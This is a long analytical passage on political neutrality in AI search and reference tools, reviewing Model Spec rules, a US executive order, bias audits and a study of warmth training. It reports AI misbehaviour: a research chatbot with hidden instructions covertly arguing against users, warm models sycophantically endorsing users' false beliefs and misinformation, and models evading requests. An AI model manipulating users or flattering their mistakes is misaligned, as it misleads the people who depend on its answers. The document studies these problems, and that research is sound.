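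Stray presents maximum equal approval as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy, but the two can give opposite results. Due weight gives a belief with millions of adherents and no serious evidence a sentence or less, while equal approval requires that its adherents be as satisfied as everyone else. For a reference tool, due weight is the better rule on questions of fact, because people consult such a tool to find out what is known. Equal approval is more useful on questions of value, where counting publications would mostly measure which moral views professors and journalists hold.

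Giving views due weight depends largely on deciding which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors debate that question in public. A search assistant chooses its sources in a second or two, out of users' sight, and prominence on the web is a poor substitute for prominence in reliable sources. The DuckDuckGo summary that falsely reported President Trump's death from rabies gave far too much weight to a running joke on a Reddit forum.

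The due-weight rule also makes a tool slow to reflect a dissenting view that turns out to be right. In the early 1980s most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren blamed a bacterium. A reference tool that followed the rule would have favored the specialists' view, and Marshall and Warren later won a Nobel Prize. This drawback is probably worth accepting, since most lone dissenters are wrong and a search tool can't tell in advance which ones are right. The tool can reduce the problem by reporting how sure the experts are. Writing "most doctors think ulcers come from stress" instead of "ulcers come from stress" leaves open the possibility that a dissenter is right.

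### The librarians' debate

Librarians have argued for decades about whether neutrality is a virtue or an excuse. In his 1962 lecture *The Creed of a Librarian: No Politics, No Religion, No Morals*, the British librarian D. J. Foskett argued that librarians should keep their own convictions out of their service so that they can help readers of any persuasion. The American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights applies a similar principle to collections, which should include material on all points of view.

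By the end of the 1960s, a group within the association wanted it to take stands on matters such as war and racism. David Berninghausen replied in *Library Journal* in 1972 that taking positions on issues outside librarianship would undermine the association's defense of intellectual freedom. Four years later, Robert Hauptman published an experiment that embarrassed Berninghausen's side. He had asked librarians at 13 libraries to help him find out how to make a bomb that could blow up a suburban house, and none of them refused on ethical grounds.

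The association debated neutrality again at a meeting in 2018. James LaRue, who ran its Office for Intellectual Freedom, defended neutrality as refusing to shut people out because of what they think. Chris Bourg, director of the libraries at MIT, argued that libraries had never been neutral, because they choose what to buy and how to classify it in a society that is already unequal.

The library catalog provides some of the best evidence for Bourg's side. For decades, American libraries filed books on certain migrants under the Library of Congress heading "Illegal aliens." Catalogers could regard this as a plain label, but many of the people it described found it insulting. Students at Dartmouth College asked for a change in 2014. The Library of Congress agreed in 2016, but Republicans in Congress objected, and the Library didn't adopt the replacement headings, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal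 immigration," until 2021. Language models learn many old terms, which can seem neutral just because people have stopped noticing them.

Hauptman's bomb example is less of a problem for neutrality than it looks, because refusing to help blow up a house takes no side on a contested question. A tool can have safety rules without taking political positions. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI separates content that a model must not produce from topics that it must not dodge. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative," which is much the same argument that the critics in the library world make.

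Tools with a narrow job are a reasonable exception. A pension office's chatbot that won't discuss abortion isn't endorsing anything. It should do what a reference librarian does and point the person to a better place to ask. The exception doesn't apply to a general search engine, because its job includes nearly every topic.

The objection is more troubling when applied to the past. In 1850, informed Americans disagreed about slavery. A reference tool designed not to press a view would have laid out both sides, and we would now think badly of it. I doubt that this defeats the rule, because the owners of a tool that did press a view would also have lived in 1850, and many of them would have had it defend slavery.

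Part of the objection is still right. Due weight depends on what reliable sources have published, and some groups have had much less chance to publish than others. A tool that summarizes the published record on a colonial war will mostly summarize the colonizers' accounts. It can look harder for other accounts and mention that few survive, without taking a side, though both steps take more effort than copying the top five results.

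### OpenAI's objectivity clauses

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives a general assistant different neutrality instructions for different types of questions. On factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it can just chat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should clearly state that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

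Other clauses correspond quite closely to the four kinds of neutrality. The model should avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless quoting or citing someone. It should give the strongest arguments for each position. It must not steer users toward an agenda of its own through manipulation or selective emphasis. It should also write a critique of OpenAI when a user asks for one, which is a fair test of neutrality of self.

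OpenAI's rule on weight is vaguer than Wikipedia's. OpenAI wants the model to give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support." These often go together, but many people accept astrology despite almost no evidence for it. The rule leaves the model to work out which should count for more and whose acceptance matters.

OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should answer yes and not describe the matter as complex. It also should not add a side that nobody asked about. A user who asks if it is all right to celebrate Independence Day should get a cheerful yes, and OpenAI marks a reply full of critical reflection on the nation's past as a violation. Such a reply is at fault for implying that there is a correct way to celebrate, even though it contains no falsehood or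 explicit verdict.

OpenAI concedes that its approach may be controversial, since a model may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company chose this restraint because it does not want to settle moral questions on society's behalf. That is a good reason, though the exception for human rights shows that the company cannot avoid settling a few of these questions.

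For reference tools, the weakest point is that objectivity is only a default, which users and developers can explicitly override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved answer begins with "No." OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Allowing this makes sense for a debating app, but in a product that looks like a search engine, it would produce the hidden bias that the argument for neutrality warns about. OpenAI does hold ChatGPT itself to a stricter standard, under which third-party customization must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

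A comparison with the August text in 日本時事新聞 shows that the October 2026 version drops the heading "Seek the truth together," under which these clauses appeared in 2025. According to Newsroom America, the default is still one of the stronger ones, so users still have to ask for a partisan answer.

This matters more now that assistants store information from past conversations. A model may have a record from last month's chats that a user votes Republican, and could easily slant an answer about taxes to match. The new text, 日本時事新聞 reports, also requires the model to distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. So it can keep its answers short for a user who prefers them that way without being asked again, but it should not adopt the user's politics.

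Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The same is true of some older examples, such as the one about tall people playing sports.

### The US executive order of July 2025

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on July 23, sets two requirements for the language models that federal agencies buy. They must be "truth-seeking," which means they prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality," which means they are nonpartisan and do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan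 judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order responded to behavior that would be a failure in any reference tool. An image generator had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because its makers had put diversity ahead of accuracy.

The order's wording makes it an obviously flawed definition of neutrality, though, because it calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no dogma from the other side. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" at the signing. A company trying to comply could reasonably conclude that it would lose a contract for leaning left but might not for leaning right. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, asked what freedom from such dogmas would mean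 in practice, since it surely could not mean that algorithms must favor discrimination. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute in New York, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

The word "intentionally" also narrows the rule considerably. If a model leans because of its training data and nobody meant it to, its developer has not broken the ban on encoding judgments. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* holds that bias often enters this way. On disclosure, however, the order is stricter than OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI allows a developer to give a model a hidden position on affirmative action, but in a model sold to a federal agency, such a position would have to be easy for the user to discover.

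The order gave the White House's budget office 120 days to write guidance. The office issued it in December 2025, telling agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), notes that the order allows exceptions for national security systems. The order applies mainly to the government, so a company can still sell the public a chatbot with any political slant. The indirect effect could be larger. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) points to the size of federal purchasing, which gives companies a reason to fit the models they sell to everyone to the government's requirements.

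### Four queries

If someone asks "Is the earth flat?", the tool should say no, give the correct shape (a sphere, slightly flattened at the poles), and perhaps link to photographs from space. Due weight gives the flat-earth view no space in this answer. Maximum equal approval is a bad standard here, because flat-earthers are unlikely to find a correct answer as fair as everyone else does. Neutral wording still matters, since the person asking may be eight years old or have an uncle who has been sending them flat-earth videos. The answer doesn't need a remark about people who believe otherwise. If the query is "why do people think the earth is flat," the tool should describe those beliefs accurately.

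**"Is abortion wrong?"** This is a dispute about values, so a reference tool should not answer yes or no. It should explain what people disagree about, chiefly the moral status of the fetus and a woman's authority over her own body, and give each side's best arguments in a form its supporters would recognize. Maximum equal approval suits this question well.

Neutral wording on abortion is difficult because each side's name for itself contains part of its argument. The Associated Press tells its reporters to write "anti-abortion" and "abortion-rights" instead of "pro-life" and "pro-choice." That is a sensible model for a search tool, although some people on both sides dislike it.

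OpenAI's exception for human rights does not help with disputes like the one over abortion. Opponents believe abortion violates a fundamental right, and supporters believe banning it does, so a model would have to choose a side before applying the exception. In practice, the exception covers only acts that almost everyone now agrees are wrong.

Some questions about abortion have factual answers, however, such as whether it is legal at ten weeks in Ohio and whether it causes breast cancer (large studies have found that it does not). A tool that responds to these with "there are many perspectives" evades the question, and it may harm someone who has to make a decision within days.

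**"Falklands or Malvinas?"** No one-word name for these islands is neutral. Britain, which governs them, calls them the Falklands, while Argentina, which claims them, calls them the Malvinas. The United Nations writes "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" in English, which is fair but clumsy and still has to put one name first.

The tool can make up for this with the rest of the answer: "English speakers usually call them the Falkland Islands, and Argentina calls them the Islas Malvinas. Britain governs them, and Argentina claims them." Both governments could accept each statement as accurate. "The islands are British" is shorter, but it takes Britain's side in the dispute. But someone who searches for "Malvinas weather" should get the weather, under the name they used, without a paragraph on sovereignty.

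Another option is to show people the name that their own country prefers. Google did this in February 2025, after Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico. Its maps showed "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. This avoids conflict with each government and probably reduces complaints. But it hides the dispute from people in the two countries involved, who see only one name. For a reference tool, showing both names everywhere would be better.

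A search or reference tool doesn't need to be neutral about phones. Someone who asks "Best phone to buy?" wants a recommendation, like the shoppers in the Glasgow experiment, and answering "it depends on your needs" tends to send them elsewhere for advice. The tool should name one or two phones, give the price and the reason, and mention what would change the advice, such as wanting a better camera.

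Neutrality of self, on the other hand, matters more here than in any of the other three queries. Google sells phones, and it also earns money from advertisers who sell them. The sites whose reviews an assistant summarizes often earn a commission when a reader buys something, so the assistant's sources may have a stake even if its operator does not. OpenAI has committed to optimizing answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This is the right commitment, but a shopper can't tell from an answer whether OpenAI has kept it, because a paid recommendation can use exactly the same words as an honest one.

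## How neutrality is tested and what the tests find

A slanted answer seldom looks slanted by itself, so testers need something to compare it with. They can use the answer the same system gives to a person with different politics, or the case it makes for the other side. They can also show the answer to readers from both parties, or to a journalist who already knows the story.

### The same question from different people

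In the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton tested whether ChatGPT's answers depended on who was asking. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put each question to ChatGPT four times in the user's own account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. One question, which also mentioned the cost of living, was "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?"

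The test needs repeats because ChatGPT words its answer differently every time, even for the same person. Comparing two answers with the same memory setting shows how much the slant varies by chance, and only a larger gap between answers with and without memory counts as an effect of memory. Two AI judges, one made by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory.

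Memory changed the slant of ChatGPT's answers by about a tenth of a point more than chance did. On average, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

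The average change was small, but some ratings changed a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. For a Republican in Ohio worried about drug prices, the rating went from −1.5 to 0. The judges rated the Ohio answer as more balanced even though it moved toward the user's party, so adapting to the user doesn't always make an answer less neutral. But it does mean that two neighbors can get different accounts of the same race. The results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change.

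OpenAI has tested what happens when the question itself reveals the asker's politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics, with five prompts on each that run from charged liberal to charged conservative. The neutral prompt about the Mexican border asks how it affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control." A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, then scores each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five faults:

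- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side only
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced a moderate amount, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones.

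A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The five prompts on each topic also differ somewhat in content as well as tone. On young motherhood, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?", while a mildly conservative one is about why the media opposes having children young. Good answers to these would differ, so a tester can't detect bias just by comparing the replies. The result depends on the grader's standard for a fair reply, and here the grader came from the same family as the models that did best.

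OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of the responses in that traffic had nothing to do with politics. If one response in twenty were political, up to one in 500 political responses could show signs of bias, which is still low but 20 times the overall rate.

OpenAI left web search out of the test on the grounds that separate systems find and select the sources. For search tools, this is the biggest gap, because a model that uses its sources evenhandedly can still produce a one-sided answer if the sources themselves are one-sided.

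OpenAI's newer test suite doesn't fill this gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover every text-related section of the company's rules for its models. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded the responses. The paper gives no separate score for political bias, so we can't tell from it whether the 2025 improvement lasted.

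Outside researchers have often used political questionnaires instead, and these usually place leading models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three such questionnaires and varied only the asker's stated identity. They concluded from 30,990 responses that the questionnaires partly measure how models adapt to whoever they infer is asking. A model may therefore lean differently with a Texan rancher or a Boston student than it does in a test that uses one anonymous prompt.

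### The best case for each side

In another design, testers give the model paired requests that a fair assistant should handle equally well. They might ask for a persuasive essay on why the Democrats' health policy is better, then for the same essay about the Republicans'. If one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the model has favored a side, even though each reply did roughly what the user asked.

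Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and summaries of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

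Two rivals scored higher than Anthropic's own models in its test, which counts in the test's favor. But the comparison with GPT-5 was uneven, because Anthropic ran the Claude models with their usual system prompt, which told them to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company had found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

Anthropic also checked the grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs in a subsample, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two models are consistent graders, but they learned from much the same web pages and could share a political lean. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Part of Llama's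 low score therefore depends on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment. It probably should, since only one of the two users gets what they asked for.

*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, says that by October 2026 Anthropic was reporting 99% even-handedness for its Claude 5.5 models. The site could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used, how they were graded, or the margin of error. It ran its own test of 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, and the two Claude models it tested were even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Thirty-six pairs are too few to distinguish a score of 99% from, for instance, 92%.

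A high score on paired requests also doesn't show what a model does when nobody specifies a side. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology came closer to testing this before Sweden's 2026 election. They gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared them with the parties' positions. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports no clear preference for any party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

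An earlier version of Grok had done well on Anthropic's pairs. The versions differ, but a single model could produce both results, because it could argue either side well on request and still favor one. The Swedish finding also doesn't quite establish neutrality, because a model that usually ends up in the middle of Swedish politics agrees with the centrists, and voters to the left or right could fairly call that a position.

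### Models told to pick a candidate

Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. It ruled out neutral answers by telling the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to the Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026).

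These percentages show how consistently each model leaned, but not how far. A model that slightly preferred the same party in every race would score 100%. The format of a question can also change the apparent lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight smaller models in 14 languages, varied a well-known political questionnaire in 300 ways. Most models scored as left-leaning and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected their scores.

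OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface and that ChatGPT itself declines to name a candidate. The Princeton audit largely supports this. But according to Сизов, Parikh later got the consumer apps to make recommendations with simple prompts, and the choices were much the same. OpenAI's objection also barely applies to the many products that companies build through the developer interface, including some search and help tools.

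Convovo's most useful evidence for search is what the models looked up before choosing. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the social network X in 41%, along with nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. The answer to an ordinary question about a candidate could draw on the same sources, even if it recommended no one.

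### What readers notice

A grader's idea of fairness may not match the public's, so Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked the public. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed people anonymous answers in pairs. A participant might see two replies about gun control and judge which way each leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans.

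Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people, especially Republicans, saw less slant.

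The agreement between parties is the strongest part of this evidence, because if only Republicans had complained, they might have disliked accurate answers. The questions also mostly concerned trade-offs between values, which facts alone can't settle. Even so, a polished answer that left out half the evidence could score well, because readers can judge only what the answer includes. The test is also from spring 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

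### What journalists find in news answers

People who know a subject can spot what an answer leaves out. In an audit of news answers, a journalist asks an assistant a question the public might ask, such as why a government has just fallen, and then checks the reply and its sources.

The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an audit published in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time," and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three faults, so it would include accurate, fair answers with poorly chosen sources along with partisan answers.

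The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a more international audit with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers. Library Learning Space reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The EBU was still citing the audit in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

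None of these figures measures political lean. The part of the audit closest to neutrality concerned editorializing, in which an assistant adds an opinion to the news it is summarizing. In an example from the BBC's smaller study of February 2025, Perplexity drew on BBC coverage of the Middle East and wrote that Iran had at first shown "restraint" and called Israel's actions "aggressive." The BBC objected that this misrepresented its reporting. Such an opinion is worse than one a chatbot gives as its own, because readers see the BBC's name beside it and may think the opinion is the BBC's.

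Opinion in an assistant's answer can also come from the user. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the audit lists sycophancy among the ways an assistant can be too sensitive to a prompt's wording. It also treats an inappropriate or over-confident tone as a fault.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, as AI companies do when they grade their own models. The EBU and BBC used the report to argue that publishers need more control over how assistants use their content. The errors can still be real, but journalists who know which assistant they are grading, and whose employers are in dispute with its maker, may judge close cases against it.

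### How far a hidden lean moves people

A chatbot can have a political lean and still change few users' views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) built a chatbot with web search and other standard features and had voters in three states use it for a month. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of the groups with the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

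The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would change support by about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert campaign may have had no effect on that measure.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Covert argument also had little effect on the people it reached. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved them by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation had 54 words on basic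 income, compared with 212 in the open one.

That fits other evidence on what makes AI persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat even championship debaters, and traced its advantage to how much information it could produce quickly. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills can't contain much information.

These results weaken the worry that the operator of a reference tool could shift the public's politics by slipping opinions into answers about other subjects. They are less reassuring about slanted answers to political questions, because someone who searches for "does basic income work" has already raised the subject, and the whole answer will be about it.

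In a side test closer to this case, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced account and others a more positive one. The more positive account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly five times the effect of the covert campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. People pay attention longer in a paid discussion than when skimming a summary, so a slanted search summary would probably affect each person less, though it would reach far more people.

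Political questions are also more common when they matter most. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that politics and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September. Elections or voting accounted for 0.51%, and requests for voting advice for about 0.01%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Many voters know almost nothing about the candidates for county judge, so they would have little other information to weigh against a slanted summary.

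Public suspicion offers some protection. People in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 2,144 Americans, in which a short warning about ChatGPT's bias made it less persuasive. But the covert chatbot added arguments that people could notice, and users have less to notice when a search answer leaves arguments out. Outside auditors are better placed to catch such omissions because they can ask a tool the same questions every month, as Velez and colleagues suggest, and check whether the answers have changed.

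The experiment also measured opinions, but a slanted answer can do harm without changing them. A tenant who reads a one-sided summary of rent control may vote the same way as before but be misinformed about what the studies found.

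## What warmth and human-likeness do to accuracy and trust

A search page and a vet's help line can word the same advice differently, as long as the facts stay the same. But when researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained five language models to sound warmer, the models also got more questions wrong.

Warmth is language that expresses care, closeness or empathy toward the user. It is one part of human-likeness, which is anything that leads people to treat a system as a person, including names, faces and the pronoun "I." Both can make people trust an assistant more, but whether the extra trust helps them depends on how these traits affect the accuracy of its answers.

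### Five models retrained to sound like a friend

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, began with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o itself, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Meta's Llama on the rewritten replies.

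*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions for rewriting the replies. Each reply had to sound as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend," validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and use "we" to build a connection. In Joos's terms, this is the casual style, verging on the intimate, and is much more familiar than the consultative style of a reference desk. The experiment therefore shows what a lot of warmth does, but not whether a four-word condolence does any harm.

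The researchers checked that the training had worked by using an older model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a reply was to follow "My friend said" and "The stranger said." Replies that were more likely to follow "My friend said" counted as warmer. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The researchers then tested the original and warm models on 500 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams). They also used all 125 questions from a fourth dataset, on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They reworded the medical questions to sound as if a patient's relative were asking, with openings such as "My brother, a 15-year-old."

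GPT-4o graded the answers under lenient instructions. An answer passed if any part of it matched the correct one, so a warm model was not penalized for surrounding the right answer with reassurance. On a sample of 235 answers, the grader agreed with one human rater 90% of the time and with the other 86%.

The warm models' error rates rose on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

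Some of the wrong answers had a friendly tone. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small offered to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and replied that many people believe he escaped. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives a more dangerous example. Most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response."

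The researchers also repeated the questions with an extra sentence or two about the user's mood, their relationship with the model or what was at stake. When users expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.24 points. In another variation, the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

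### From 7 points to "up to 30%"

Ibrahim and colleagues report in their abstract that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The average increase across all five models on plain questions was 7.43 points. The breakdown in the 2025 version shows that the higher figures come from particular models in particular conditions. The table gives the increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points.

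| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |
| Llama-70b | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
| Llama-8b | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |

The top of the range comes from Qwen-32b, whose accuracy fell from 77% before the training to 49% after it when a sad user also stated a false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy drop was below the range in all four of these conditions, and Llama-8b hardly changed on plain questions. Each figure averages four tests, so the gap on a single test could be larger.

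The range of 10 to 30 points therefore describes the bad cases fairly but is a poor guide to the typical one. The publicity was also less precise than the paper. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), announcing the paper on the institute's website, wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate." Readers often forget the "up to," and a fall of 30 percentage points is not the same as a fall of 30%. Qwen-32b's accuracy, for example, fell 28 points, from 77% to 49%, which means it lost more than a third of its correct answers.

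### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the warm models had become worse in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a set of mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the general knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training had not broken their safeguards.

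Reply length explained little of the increase in errors. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies tended to contain slightly more errors. Warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate after adjustment for length.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

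This makes warmth the most likely cause, though the researchers acknowledge that their two styles may differ in other ways. The instructions for the cold replies also called for efficient, clear information, which could help a model get to the answer.

All of these tests involved retraining. The last control matters most for a company like DuckDuckGo, which relies mostly on the system prompt. In that control, the researchers used a system prompt to ask three models for the same warmth without retraining them. Accuracy still tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently.

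In the 2025 version, Qwen-32b lost about 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. The other model, Llama-70b, gained 4 points on plain questions but lost 3 to 4 when a sad or angry user also stated a false belief. An instruction to be warm doesn't always make a model less accurate, so an operator can learn its effect only by testing its own model with its own prompt. The test should include upset users and mistaken users, because the standard benchmarks missed most of the loss of accuracy.

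The five models date from 2024, and search companies now use much stronger ones. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, had fairly small gaps throughout, which suggests that better models may lose less accuracy. But one model is weak evidence of a trend, and developers' training methods have also changed.

### Extra errors in 1,000 queries

An increase of 7.43 points means about 74 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions like those in the tests. The increase would be about 119 if every user mentioned being sad, and about 110 if every user stated a false belief.

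Suppose that of 1,000 users, 50 say they are sad, another 50 state a false belief, and the other 900 just ask their question. The expected number of extra errors is 50 × 0.119 + 50 × 0.11 + 900 × 0.0743, or about 78. Each sad user has the highest risk of an extra error, but about 67 of the 78 errors go to users who just ask their question, because that group is so much larger.

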